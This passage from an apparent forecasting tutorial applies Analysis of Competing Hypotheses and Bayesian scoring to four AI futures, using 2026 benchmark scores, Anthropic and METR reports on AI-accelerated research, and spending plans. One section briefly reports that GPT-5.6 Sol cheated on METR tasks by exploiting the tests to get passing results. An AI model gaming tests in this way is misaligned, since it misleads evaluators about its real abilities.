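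The main weakness of row 1 is that too few tests are hard enough for the best models. Fable 5's score of 162.5 has a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to nearly half a year of progress. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, lists the same problem with Anthropic's own version of the index. Most of the benchmarks in that version were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, and a different but equally reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

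The start date is also a choice. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, puts the change of speed in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch's newer page also has a line for non-reasoning models, which gained 6 points a year. But the two lines overlap in time, so the difference between 14 and 6 reflects the kind of model as much as the period. Row 1 therefore leaves out the 6.

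Row 2 comes from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic checks new models against a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. In its July card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. A month later, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as without AI.

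"No doubling" is compatible with substantial acceleration. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 card gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic could have written the sentence in row 2 whether the true figure was 1.5 or 1.9. A forecaster who reads that sentence as "no speedup" will overestimate how strongly it counts against a takeoff.

A bigger weakness is that Anthropic was judging itself, with evidence that outsiders could not check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had already criticised the company's reasoning in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

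METR later looked inside the company. On 5 November, it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). By thezvi's account, METR's range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought that AI research done by AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

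Row 2 and METR's finding could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If progress doubled and AI caused 60 percent of the increase (an invented share), AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. That fits the card's estimate but isn't a doubling attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold. METR's assessment came five weeks after the cut-off, so it isn't included in the example. A matrix built in November should include it, along with whatever else became public in October.

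For row 3, Anthropic used Epoch's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human. At AL4, Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using Slack messages and other internal records. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5. The company presented the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it planned to have outside evaluators monitor them.

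Anthropic's models rated work done by Anthropic's models, which is an obvious weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged this risk and the lack of a standard method. If the same model rated every month in the same way, a constant bias would distort the 26 percent figure more than the rise. But the share of tasks above a cut-off can also jump when the underlying change is modest. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a small improvement could have brought them all up to it.

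The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure the speed of research. If that 26 percent of the work had once taken 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real figure could be higher, since AI also helps with most of the other work, or lower, if Claude leads many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

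The total in row 4 comes from the four companies' spending plans. The Financial Times added these up after the first-quarter results, and Tom's Hardware reported the sum in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The total was 77 percent more than the previous year's $410 billion. It was probably too low by September, because in July Fortune reported that Amazon would spend about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. The example keeps the spring total because replacing two of the four plans would mix dates in one row.

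Row 4 measures dollars, but the definitions in step 1 depend on computing power. Capital spending also pays for land, buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. If chip prices rise, a company can spend more without getting more chips. Chips ordered in 2026 may not run until 2027. Companies can also cut their spending plans as easily as Amazon and Alphabet raised theirs.

The test in row 5, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to a model and carries out the model's moves. The starting score of 0.5 percent is Claude Opus 4.6's, from the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and the foundation reported GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent in *OpenAI's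 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the game. The change of harness raised the score by 37 points. Row 5 uses the standard harness because ARC Prize treats it as the fair way to compare models from different companies. The row's main weakness is that the test only came out in March 2026. Nobody knows how fast scores would have risen in 2024 or 2025, so a forecaster can't say whether a gain of 62 points in six months is faster than usual.

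### Why METR's time horizon stays out

Many people would expect the matrix to include METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on the tasks. One task, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, took people about eight hours. GPT-2 could manage only tasks that take people about two seconds, whereas GPT-5 could do tasks that take them around three hours.

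In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats when it gets a passing result by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Counting such runs as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes.

Going from 11 hours to 270 takes about 4.6 doublings. If horizons doubled every six months, that would be nearly 28 months of progress, slightly more than the entire forecast period. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at about 12 hours, so someone who expects a plateau could choose 11 and report that progress had stopped, while someone who expects a takeoff could choose 270 and report explosive progress.

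A row that listed all three figures would satisfy the wording rules, but it would provide almost no evidence about which future is coming. METR did not regard the June figures as robust and had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Analysts could add the measure back when METR has longer tasks and a settled rule for handling cheating.

### What each side would add

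Someone who expects AI progress to plateau might start with an Anthropic scenario, described by The Decoder, in which the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves or shortages of energy and chips slow progress. But the scenario is a possibility rather than an observation, and Anthropic considers it unlikely because it sees no flattening so far.

A better row, based on Epoch's data, is "No model in Epoch's table released between 10 June and 13 August 2026 beat the ECI score of Claude Fable 5." The highest-scoring models released in that period were Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, below Fable 5's 162.5. The row includes dates, a source and a clear measurement, and it contains no interpretation.

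This evidence fails because a gap of this length between records is about as likely under steady progress as at the start of a plateau. The record stood for 96 days after September 2024 and then for another 104 days, both during the straight-line growth in row 1. Fable 5's record lasted 86 days, until Astra broke it. The window is also suspicious because it opens the day after a record. Over fixed one-year windows, the best score rose 17 points in the year to September 2026, compared with 13 the year before. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but it gives no sign of a slowdown.

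Takeoff believers have more evidence to cite. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's version of the index, on which growth sped up by a factor of 4.28 if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.6, or 1.86 if it comes one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. The larger figure depends on a jump over about two months to a single model, Mythos Preview, so this row has much the same problem as METR's time horizon.

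A more promising candidate is Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The change is large and happened inside a leading developer. But Redwood Research has argued that even a 90 percent share would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. The Decoder adds that people at Anthropic still had to review the code, and that review had become the bottleneck.

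A takeoff believer should therefore ask whether the share would have been much lower if no takeoff were coming. It probably wouldn't have been, because good coding tools would also produce a high share in a world where chips set the speed of progress, or in one where progress stalls in 2027. Row 3 covers more of the research process and bears more directly on a takeoff, so the example uses it instead. The forecaster should still list the rejected candidates beside the matrix, with the reason for rejecting each, so that a colleague who disagrees can put one back and see whether the ranking changes.

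## Steps 3 to 5: filling in the matrix and ranking the scenarios

Four scenarios and five rows make a matrix of 20 cells. Before filling them in, a forecaster has to decide what a mark means, because ACH has no clear definition of "consistent". Mandel and colleagues list several possible meanings: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, whether one makes the other plausible or even necessary, or how similar the two seem.

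These meanings can lead to opposite marks. Row 3, for example, is Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" a rising share of its AI research. A forecaster who asks how probable the statement would be in each future may give takeoff the best mark. One who asks which future is most probable given the statement also has to consider the priors. With the illustrative figures used below, updating on this statement alone puts compute-bound progress at 42 percent and takeoff at 28 percent, so compute-bound progress gets the best mark. A forecaster who goes by resemblance will give takeoff a double plus, because people picture AI doing AI research when they hear the word.

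Karvetski and Mandel warn that the same analyst may even switch meanings within a single case. The example therefore uses only the first meaning, the likelihood, as the British handbook recommends.

Using the likelihood helps by making people think about the other hypotheses. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, repeat a story about an analyst who learns of krypton gas in an oil-producing Middle Eastern country. Krypton can be a sign of nuclear enrichment, so if the analyst asks how probable enrichment is, given the gas, the answer will probably be "high". If the analyst instead asks how probable the gas would be without enrichment, they may remember that oil companies use krypton to test pipelines for leaks.

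But the likelihood question can mislead when the evidence helps to cause the outcome. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. He probably meant to deter the Soviets, which would make missiles less likely. But an analyst who asks how likely the warning would be if missiles were on their way might take it as a sign of missiles, since presidents seldom give such warnings without a reason. For evidence that acts as a cause in this way, Pope and Jøsang recommend asking directly how probable the hypothesis is with the evidence and without it.

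The spending plans of four large technology companies (row 4) are partly a cause, because money spent in 2026 pays for some of the computing power of 2027. A forecaster can estimate both how likely the plans are under each future and how much they change each future's probability, then compare the answers. For example, if the plans raise the probability of a takeoff from 15 to 18 percent, they must be 1.2 times as likely under takeoff as they are on average across the futures.

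### The completed matrix

Each cell shows how likely we were to see roughly this evidence by the end of September 2026 if this future is coming between October 2026 and the end of 2028. The estimates below are illustrative judgments.

| Evidence | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | Restraint | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best ECI score rose about 14 points a year | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
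| 2. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 3. Share of research that Claude "leads" rose to 26 percent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 4. Four companies planned $725 billion of capital spending | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5. Best ARC-AGI-3 score rose to 62.7 percent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

The figures in a row don't have to sum to 1, because each is the probability of the same evidence in a different future. Only their ratios affect the result, so dividing all four likelihoods by a hundred would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter that a score of exactly 62.7 percent is very unlikely in every future.

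In row 1, compute-bound progress gets 0.8 because a growing supply of chips should produce a steady climb. Takeoff and plateau are harder to judge. Both need a 12-month period that ends by December 2028, so both must begin by January 2028, 15 months after the cut-off. A takeoff that close might already have bent the line upwards, and a plateau might already have flattened it. But either could still start in 2027, and a takeoff could be visible only in models that a company hasn't released, so takeoff gets 0.5 and plateau 0.4. Someone who expects progress to stop without warning would give plateau a higher score. Restraint gets 0.6 because governments can limit training after steady progress too, though a sudden speedup would give them more reason to.

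The disputed figure in row 2 is the 0.5 for takeoff. Someone who expects a takeoff might say 0.8, since a takeoff in 2028 needn't have shown up in one company's system card in September 2026, and a company that judges itself may be slow to announce a doubling. A sceptic might say 0.3, because a takeoff so close should already have doubled progress at a leading developer. The other three futures get high figures because none of them requires a doubling. Restraint gets the lowest of the three because news of a doubling could lead to restraint.

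Forecasters can check a row like this by imagining different evidence. If the likelihoods of Anthropic's statement are 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the likelihoods of any other statement, such as a reported doubling, must total 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. Some other statement would then have been ten times as likely under takeoff as under plateau, whereas the actual statement is only 1.9 times as likely under plateau as under takeoff. If ten to one seems too strong, the forecaster should change the original figures. Pope and Jøsang make a similar point about Heuer's medical example, in which the absence of a fever might be more informative than a fever.

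In row 3, takeoff gets 0.8 because AI would have to take over much of the research before or during a takeoff. Compute-bound progress gets 0.4 because AI could lead many research tasks while a shortage of chips still delayed experiments, but that future doesn't require such a fast rise. Plateau gets 0.2 because AI would have had to become much better at research shortly before progress slowed by half. Someone who expects a plateau could choose 0.4 instead, arguing that Anthropic's staff had just learned to delegate more, which might happen in any future. Restraint gets 0.5 because rapid automation of AI research would give governments and developers a reason to step in.

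Plateau also gets 0.2 in row 5. If training methods were nearly exhausted, one might expect models to struggle first with unfamiliar problems such as the games in this test. But developers had six months to prepare for the test, and early gains on a new test may be easy to make. A forecaster who accepts this objection would bring all four figures in the row closer together.

Row 4 has 0.9 for every scenario because companies set their budgets according to what they expect, and in the spring of 2026 they probably expected much the same thing whichever future was coming. Multiplying every scenario's total by 0.9 wouldn't change the ranking, so in step 4 the forecaster moves the row to the separate list of rejected evidence. Mandel and colleagues complain that official guidance includes almost nothing on how to judge which evidence is useful, but a forecaster who uses likelihoods can calculate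 how useful each piece is from the ratio in the last column.

### Two rankings from the same judgments

To rank the scenarios Heuer's way, the forecaster has to turn the likelihoods into minuses. In the example, a cell gets −2 if its likelihood is at most a quarter of the highest in its row, and −1 if it is more than a quarter but at most half. Heuer set no such thresholds, so these are a convention.

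Plateau gets −1 in row 1 and −2 in each of rows 3 and 5. Compute-bound progress gets −1 in row 3, where its 0.4 is exactly half of takeoff's 0.8. No other cell gets a minus. The second ranking applies Bayes' rule to the four remaining rows, using priors that are also illustrative.

| | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency count | 0 | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| Product of the four likelihoods | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.015 | 0.144 |
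| Probability with equal priors | 33% | 35% | 3% | 29% |
| Illustrative priors | 15% | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Probability with those priors | 19% | 61% | 3% | 17% |

By the inconsistency count, takeoff and restraint tie for first and compute-bound progress comes third. With equal priors, compute-bound progress is narrowly first, and with the illustrative priors it is far ahead. (All these percentages are shares of the 90 percent that belongs to the four named futures, so the 61 percent is about 55 percent of the whole.)

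Part of the difference comes from the thresholds. Compared with takeoff, compute-bound progress fits row 1 better by 1.6 to 1 and row 2 by 1.8 to 1. Takeoff fits row 3 better by 2 to 1 and row 5 by 1.33 to 1. Together, the four rows favour compute-bound progress by only 1.08 to 1. But the count includes only ratios of at least 2, so only row 3 affects it. If the forecaster had written 0.41 instead of 0.40 for compute-bound progress in row 3, the minus would have disappeared and three scenarios would have tied for first, but the probability of compute-bound progress with equal priors would have risen by less than one percentage point.

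The thresholds also help restraint. It never has the highest likelihood in a row, but it is never far enough behind to get a minus. Multiplying the likelihoods includes these small shortfalls and puts restraint third.

The rest of the difference comes from the priors, which the count leaves out. Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH can depart from Bayes' rule when the priors are far from equal, as they were in the problem with the four tribes. Here the forecaster starts with compute-bound progress three times as probable as takeoff, and the evidence raises this only to 3.24 times. The clear lead of compute-bound progress therefore comes mostly from the prior. The evidence mainly lowers the probability of plateau, from 25 to 3 percent. About 16 of those 22 points go to compute-bound progress because it already had the highest probability of the remaining scenarios.

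### Where the priors could come from

The simplest choice is to give every hypothesis the same prior. Pope and Jøsang recommend this for events that can happen only once, and strongly discourage anything else. They argue that unequal priors introduce bias, and that anyone who has a reason to think one hypothesis is more probable should put that reason in the matrix as evidence, where others can see it.

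This would protect against counting the same fact twice. Suppose a forecaster gives compute-bound progress a prior of 45 percent because AI has improved steadily since 2024. Row 1 is also about that improvement, so the forecaster has counted it in both the prior and the matrix.

However, equal priors are a judgment too. They change when someone splits or merges the hypotheses, and they ignore how much each hypothesis covers. Compute-bound progress can be slow, steady or fast, as long as chips are the limiting factor, whereas a takeoff has to meet several conditions at once by the end of 2028. The illustrative priors give compute-bound progress a higher probability mainly for this reason.

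A forecaster could also look at the history of other technologies. Suppose the records of several technologies provide 40 periods of 27 months, and in 16 of them progress fell below half its earlier speed for reasons other than a shortage of supplies (the 40 and the 16 are invented). Plateau and restraint would then start with a combined 40 percent, as they do in the example. It is hard to decide which technologies are similar enough to AI. History also helps little with takeoff, because no earlier technology did its own research.

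Published forecasts are another source of priors, if they predate the evidence. In 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted that a self-improvement loop would begin between 2027 and 2035. Spreading that prediction evenly over the nine years gives 2027 and 2028 a combined probability of 22 percent. A forecaster who thinks the group has an even chance of being right, and expects no takeoff otherwise, would halve that to 11 percent. This is only a rough guide, since a loop could begin in 2028 without doubling the speed of progress by December, and the group already knew about some of the growth in row 1. A forecast from September 2026 would be a worse prior, because the forecasters had probably seen the evidence in all five rows.

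Whatever the source of their priors, forecasters should write them down before filling in the matrix, so that they can't adjust the priors to get the result they want. Readers with other priors can then see where the result would change. For example, with these likelihoods, takeoff ranks above compute-bound progress for anyone whose prior for takeoff is more than 1.08 times their prior for compute-bound progress.

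### Should supporting evidence count?

Heuer's rule of counting only the minuses is controversial even apart from the priors. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he appealed to the scientific method, in which researchers try to reject hypotheses and only tentatively accept those they can't refute. He admitted that analysts can't fully apply this method to intuitive judgments. His practical argument was that anyone can make a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas clear evidence against one is hard to find and therefore worth more.

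This argument is partly right. A likelihood close to zero can make a hypothesis very improbable no matter what else is in its column, while a likelihood can never be higher than 1, so no single cell can do as much in a hypothesis's favor. But evidence against one hypothesis is also evidence for its rivals. Row 3 supports takeoff because the evidence in it would be unlikely in a plateau. An analyst who compares the cells in a row will notice this. One who judges each cell separately might mark an item "highly consistent" with one hypothesis and "neutral" for another, and lose the difference because neither mark is a minus.

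Mandel and his co-authors think Heuer's rule may come from a misuse of the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas. Popper argued that scientists can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. He was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one contrary fact seldom settles those. The same is true of the four AI futures. They concern a period that begins in October 2026, so nothing before then could strictly refute any of them, and the lowest likelihood in the matrix is 0.2.

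In their example of the defect, hypothesis B, with marks of {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}, ranks above hypothesis A, with {2, 2, 2, 2, −2}. If the marks from −2 to 2 stand for likelihoods of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.066 for A and 0.026 for B, so the evidence favours A by 2.5 to 1. But if −2 stands for 0.01, A falls to 0.0066 and the evidence favours B by 4 to 1. The evidence favours neither when the item marked −2 has a likelihood of about 0.04 under A. Heuer's rule therefore gives the right answer if a double minus means that the evidence nearly refutes the hypothesis, but the wrong one if it means only "rather unlikely", and the matrix doesn't show which the analyst meant.

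Niemoczynski (2025) raises a more radical objection in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The paper argues that ACH has the logic of refutation wrong. If a theory implies that we should observe something and we don't, we can conclude that the theory is false, but not that the remaining theories are probable. A hypothesis may have little evidence against it only because nobody has looked in the right place.

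Restraint is in this position in the AI matrix because none of the rows is about laws, agreements or developers' decisions to pause. It therefore had little chance of getting a minus, and its tie for first place means very little. In step 4, Heuer tells analysts to add whatever is missing, so anyone who wants to use the matrix for a real forecast should add a row about restraint.

Niemoczynski proposes replacing ACH with inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence, as long as the explanation is good enough. Analysts using his method rate how well each hypothesis fits each item of evidence, from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong), and choose the hypothesis with the highest total.

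He illustrates this with an invented case about whether India is testing nuclear weapons. Instruments have picked up seismic signals that could come from a test or from natural causes. There are no detectable radioactive isotopes, but satellite images show more construction at known test sites. Concealed testing scores highest with 20 points, against 15 for natural seismic activity and 11 for no testing. But by his count of contrary evidence, natural seismic activity would rank first under ACH, because it has two items against it and the other hypotheses have three each.

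The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because "no testing" and "natural seismic activity" can both be true, so they aren't proper rivals. Niemoczynski also makes ACH look cruder than it is by allowing only marks for or against, whereas Heuer allowed double minuses and probabilities. He warns that analysts using ACH may reject the hypothesis of concealed testing because the expected evidence is missing, but Heuer used India's real tests of 1998 to teach analysts not to make that mistake. Niemoczynski reports no test of his own method and leaves that to future research.

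His method does use supporting evidence, and it ranks the scenarios in the AI matrix sensibly. If each fit score is five times the likelihood, compute-bound progress gets 13.5 points, takeoff 13, restraint 12.5 and plateau 8.75. Multiplying the likelihoods with equal priors gives the same order, but it makes plateau only 9 percent as probable as the leader, whereas plateau's score is 65 percent of the leader's. A reader could easily take 8.75 points to mean that a plateau is a serious possibility. "Fit" is also no better defined than "consistent", and the totals leave out the priors.

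### Other ways of scoring

Several more elaborate methods of scoring a matrix exist, and they differ in which faults they fix and how much work they need. As a measure of that work, the table shows the judgments each method requires for the four remaining rows of the AI matrix.

| Method | Judgments needed | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inconsistency count | 16 | – | Ignores support, priors and overlap between rows |
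| Weighted count | 24 | Gives less weight to doubtful or barely relevant evidence | Ignores support, priors and overlap |
| Likelihoods and priors | 19 | Uses support, degrees of fit and priors | Overlap, unless the forecaster allows for it |
| Bayesian network with one link between rows | 23 | Also handles that overlap | Needs more numbers for every further link |
| Subjective logic | At least 40 | Separates ignorance from balanced evidence | Needs software and can understate independent evidence |

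People who use ACH software usually use weighted counts. According to Karvetski and Mandel, users of a common tool from the Palo Alto Research Center rate each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low. The software turns these ratings into numbers and uses them to calculate an inconsistency score for each hypothesis.

A forecaster might give row 3 half weight, for instance, because Anthropic's own models rated the work. Plateau's total would then improve from −5 to −4, and compute-bound progress's from −1 to −0.5. Takeoff and restraint would still tie for first, since weighting doesn't change a score of zero. A forecaster who uses likelihoods doesn't need a separate weight. Row 3 records what Anthropic said, so its likelihoods should already allow for the chance that the company's rating was wrong, and halving the row's weight would count that chance twice.

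Multiplying likelihoods takes only three more judgments than a plain count, because the fourth prior follows from the other three. Its main danger is that it assumes the rows are independent within each scenario, but rows 1 and 5 both reflect the abilities of the same generation of AI models. ACH has no rule for such overlap either, as Karvetski and Mandel note. As a simple remedy, the forecaster can fill in the rows in order and judge each one as if the rows above it were already known. If steady growth in the ECI makes a jump on ARC-AGI-3 less surprising even in a plateau, the forecaster raises the likelihood for the plateau scenario in row 5.

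A Bayesian network, like the one Valtorta and colleagues proposed, can represent the overlap. To let row 5 depend on row 1, the forecaster gives two likelihoods for row 5 under each scenario, one if row 1 is true and one if it is false, which adds four numbers. Letting row 5 depend on row 3 as well brings the total to 12 extra numbers. The forecaster can then change a piece of evidence later without judging the other rows again. This is worth the extra work for a matrix that a team will update for years, but less so for one with four rows.

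Subjective logic, Pope and Jøsang's proposal, addresses a different problem. A forecaster might call a takeoff 50 percent likely because strong evidence on both sides balances out, or because there is no evidence at all, and a single probability can't show which. In subjective logic an opinion has three parts, belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which sum to 1. To get an ordinary probability, the software divides the uncertainty according to the base rate (a):

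probability = b + a × u

For example, an opinion with a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a base rate of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. This opinion is equivalent to starting with no information and then seeing seven cases in favour and one against. With the same base rate, strong but balanced evidence, which might have a belief and disbelief of 0.5 each, gives the same probability of 50 percent as complete ignorance, which has an uncertainty of 1.

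The 40 or more judgments include two numbers for each of the 16 cells, a base rate for each item of evidence and a decision about whether each item is a cause or a sign of the outcome. The software then calculates how diagnostic each item is, including how well it distinguishes between just two of the hypotheses. It can also translate the results into phrases such as "unlikely and very uncertain".

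However, the method combines evidence in a questionable way. The software computes a separate opinion on a hypothesis from each item, then merges these opinions by adding up the equivalent cases. Two opinions like the one above amount to 14 cases in favour and two against, which gives 83 percent. Under Bayes' rule, two independent items that would each raise an even chance to 80 percent would together raise it to 94 percent. The more cautious figure may be reasonable when the items overlap, but it understates the combined strength of independent items.

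Pope and Jøsang's own paper also shows that a formal method can give wrong answers when people enter the wrong numbers. In one of its examples, 1 person in 100 has a disease, and a test misses 2 percent of sick people and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. The paper swaps the two error rates and concludes that someone who tests positive has a one-in-three chance of being ill, when the correct figure is about one in two.

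For the AI matrix, using likelihoods and priors in a spreadsheet is the best compromise. This method uses all the information in the cells, a colleague can check the arithmetic in a few minutes, and anyone who disputes a figure can replace it and see how the results change.

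## Step 6: testing how far the result depends on single items and judgments

The worked example ended with 19 percent for takeoff, 61 percent for compute-bound progress, 3 percent for plateau and 17 percent for restraint. These figures are shares of the 90 percent assigned to the four named futures. They are illustrative, as are all the likelihoods and probabilities below. In step 6 the forecaster finds out which rows and cells of the matrix the results depend on. According to Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, analysts who fill in a matrix often realise that their judgment depends on a few items rather than on the mass of information they thought they were using.

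### Removing rows

The easiest test is to delete a row and recalculate. Deleting row 3, Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research, leaves three likelihoods for each future. The forecaster multiplies these by the prior:

- Takeoff: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.0300
- Compute-bound progress: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.1944
- Plateau: 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0190
- Restraint: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.0432

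The products sum to 0.2866, so takeoff gets 0.0300 ÷ 0.2866, or 10 percent. The same calculation for other deletions gives this table (some rows don't sum to 100 because of rounding):

| Deleted | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 61% | 3% | 17% |
| Row 1 (ECI scores) | 25% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Row 2 (no doubling at Anthropic) | 29% | 52% | 2% | 16% |
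| Row 3 (research that Claude leads) | 10% | 68% | 7% | 15% |
| Row 5 (ARC-AGI-3 scores) | 14% | 60% | 9% | 17% |
| Rows 2 and 3 | 17% | 62% | 6% | 15% |
| Rows 3 and 5 | 7% | 61% | 18% | 14% |

Compute-bound progress ranks first in every test, mostly because of its high prior. The probability of takeoff is less stable, falling to 10 percent without row 3 and rising to 29 percent without row 2. Both rows are statements from Anthropic, and a forecaster who distrusts the company and deletes both gets 17 percent, almost the original figure. Deleting only the statement they dislike would bias the estimate.

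Deleting one row at a time isn't enough. Plateau stays below 10 percent if the forecaster deletes either row 3 or row 5, because the other row still counts heavily against it, but it rises to 18 percent if she deletes both. Four rows make only six pairs, so a forecaster can easily try them all.

Deleting a row treats it as uninformative, but evidence can also be wrong. If Anthropic should have reported a doubling, row 2 would need the likelihoods already worked out for that case (0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2), and the probability of takeoff would rise to 63 percent. Row 2 therefore needs the most careful checking, even though it looked like the least diagnostic of the four.

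### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding rows can distort the result more than deleting them. Suppose four more benchmarks rose as sharply as ARC-AGI-3 did, and a forecaster gives each one row 5's likelihoods of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. Each new row favours takeoff over compute-bound progress by only 1.33 to 1, but if the forecaster treats the rows as independent, the four together favour it by 1.33 to the fourth power, or 3.16 to 1. Plateau practically disappears, and takeoff rises from 19 to 43 percent, one point behind compute-bound progress, so a fifth such benchmark would put takeoff first.

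The forecaster has learned much less than this suggests, because the same new models probably produced all five jumps. News coverage creates the same problem more quickly. Mint, Business Today and the Chinese technology site IT之家 all reported Anthropic's 26 percent figure. A forecaster who gave each article its own row, with row 3's likelihoods, would get 46 percent for takeoff and rank it first, based on one company's announcement.

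AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks in different fields, such as maths and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks in the same field. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks, using 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. A single component accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores.

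Other studies give different percentages. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share of one general factor at 75 percent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. But its scores come from Artificial Analysis, the leaderboard Zhu also used, so it isn't fully independent support. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent, from only 19 models and five benchmarks. In the same paper, a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge correlated at just 0.04, though that figure may also rest on very few models.

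The benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at almost everything, so models from many different years will rank in much the same order on any test. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the data were also compatible with no reduction.

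It is less clear why new models improve at so many things at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that one deep ability may help with every task, or that developers may improve many separate abilities together because customers want all of them. As slight evidence for the second explanation, the article notes that Claude models are typically strong at tasks that require a series of actions but weaker at vision and advanced maths.

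Five benchmark gains would have a common cause under either explanation, so they should not count as five independent pieces of evidence. But the explanations suggest different futures. If developers have to pay for each improvement separately, gains will continue only as long as the money and computing power last, which seems to fit compute-bound progress better than takeoff.

A rough formula shows how much the extra benchmarks are worth. If *n* tests have an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent tests:

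n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With Zhu's correlation of 0.79, the five benchmarks count as 5 ÷ 4.16, or 1.2, independent ones. The forecaster can then raise each likelihood in row 5 to the power of 1.2 instead of multiplying it in five times. This lowers takeoff's probability from 43 percent to 20 percent.

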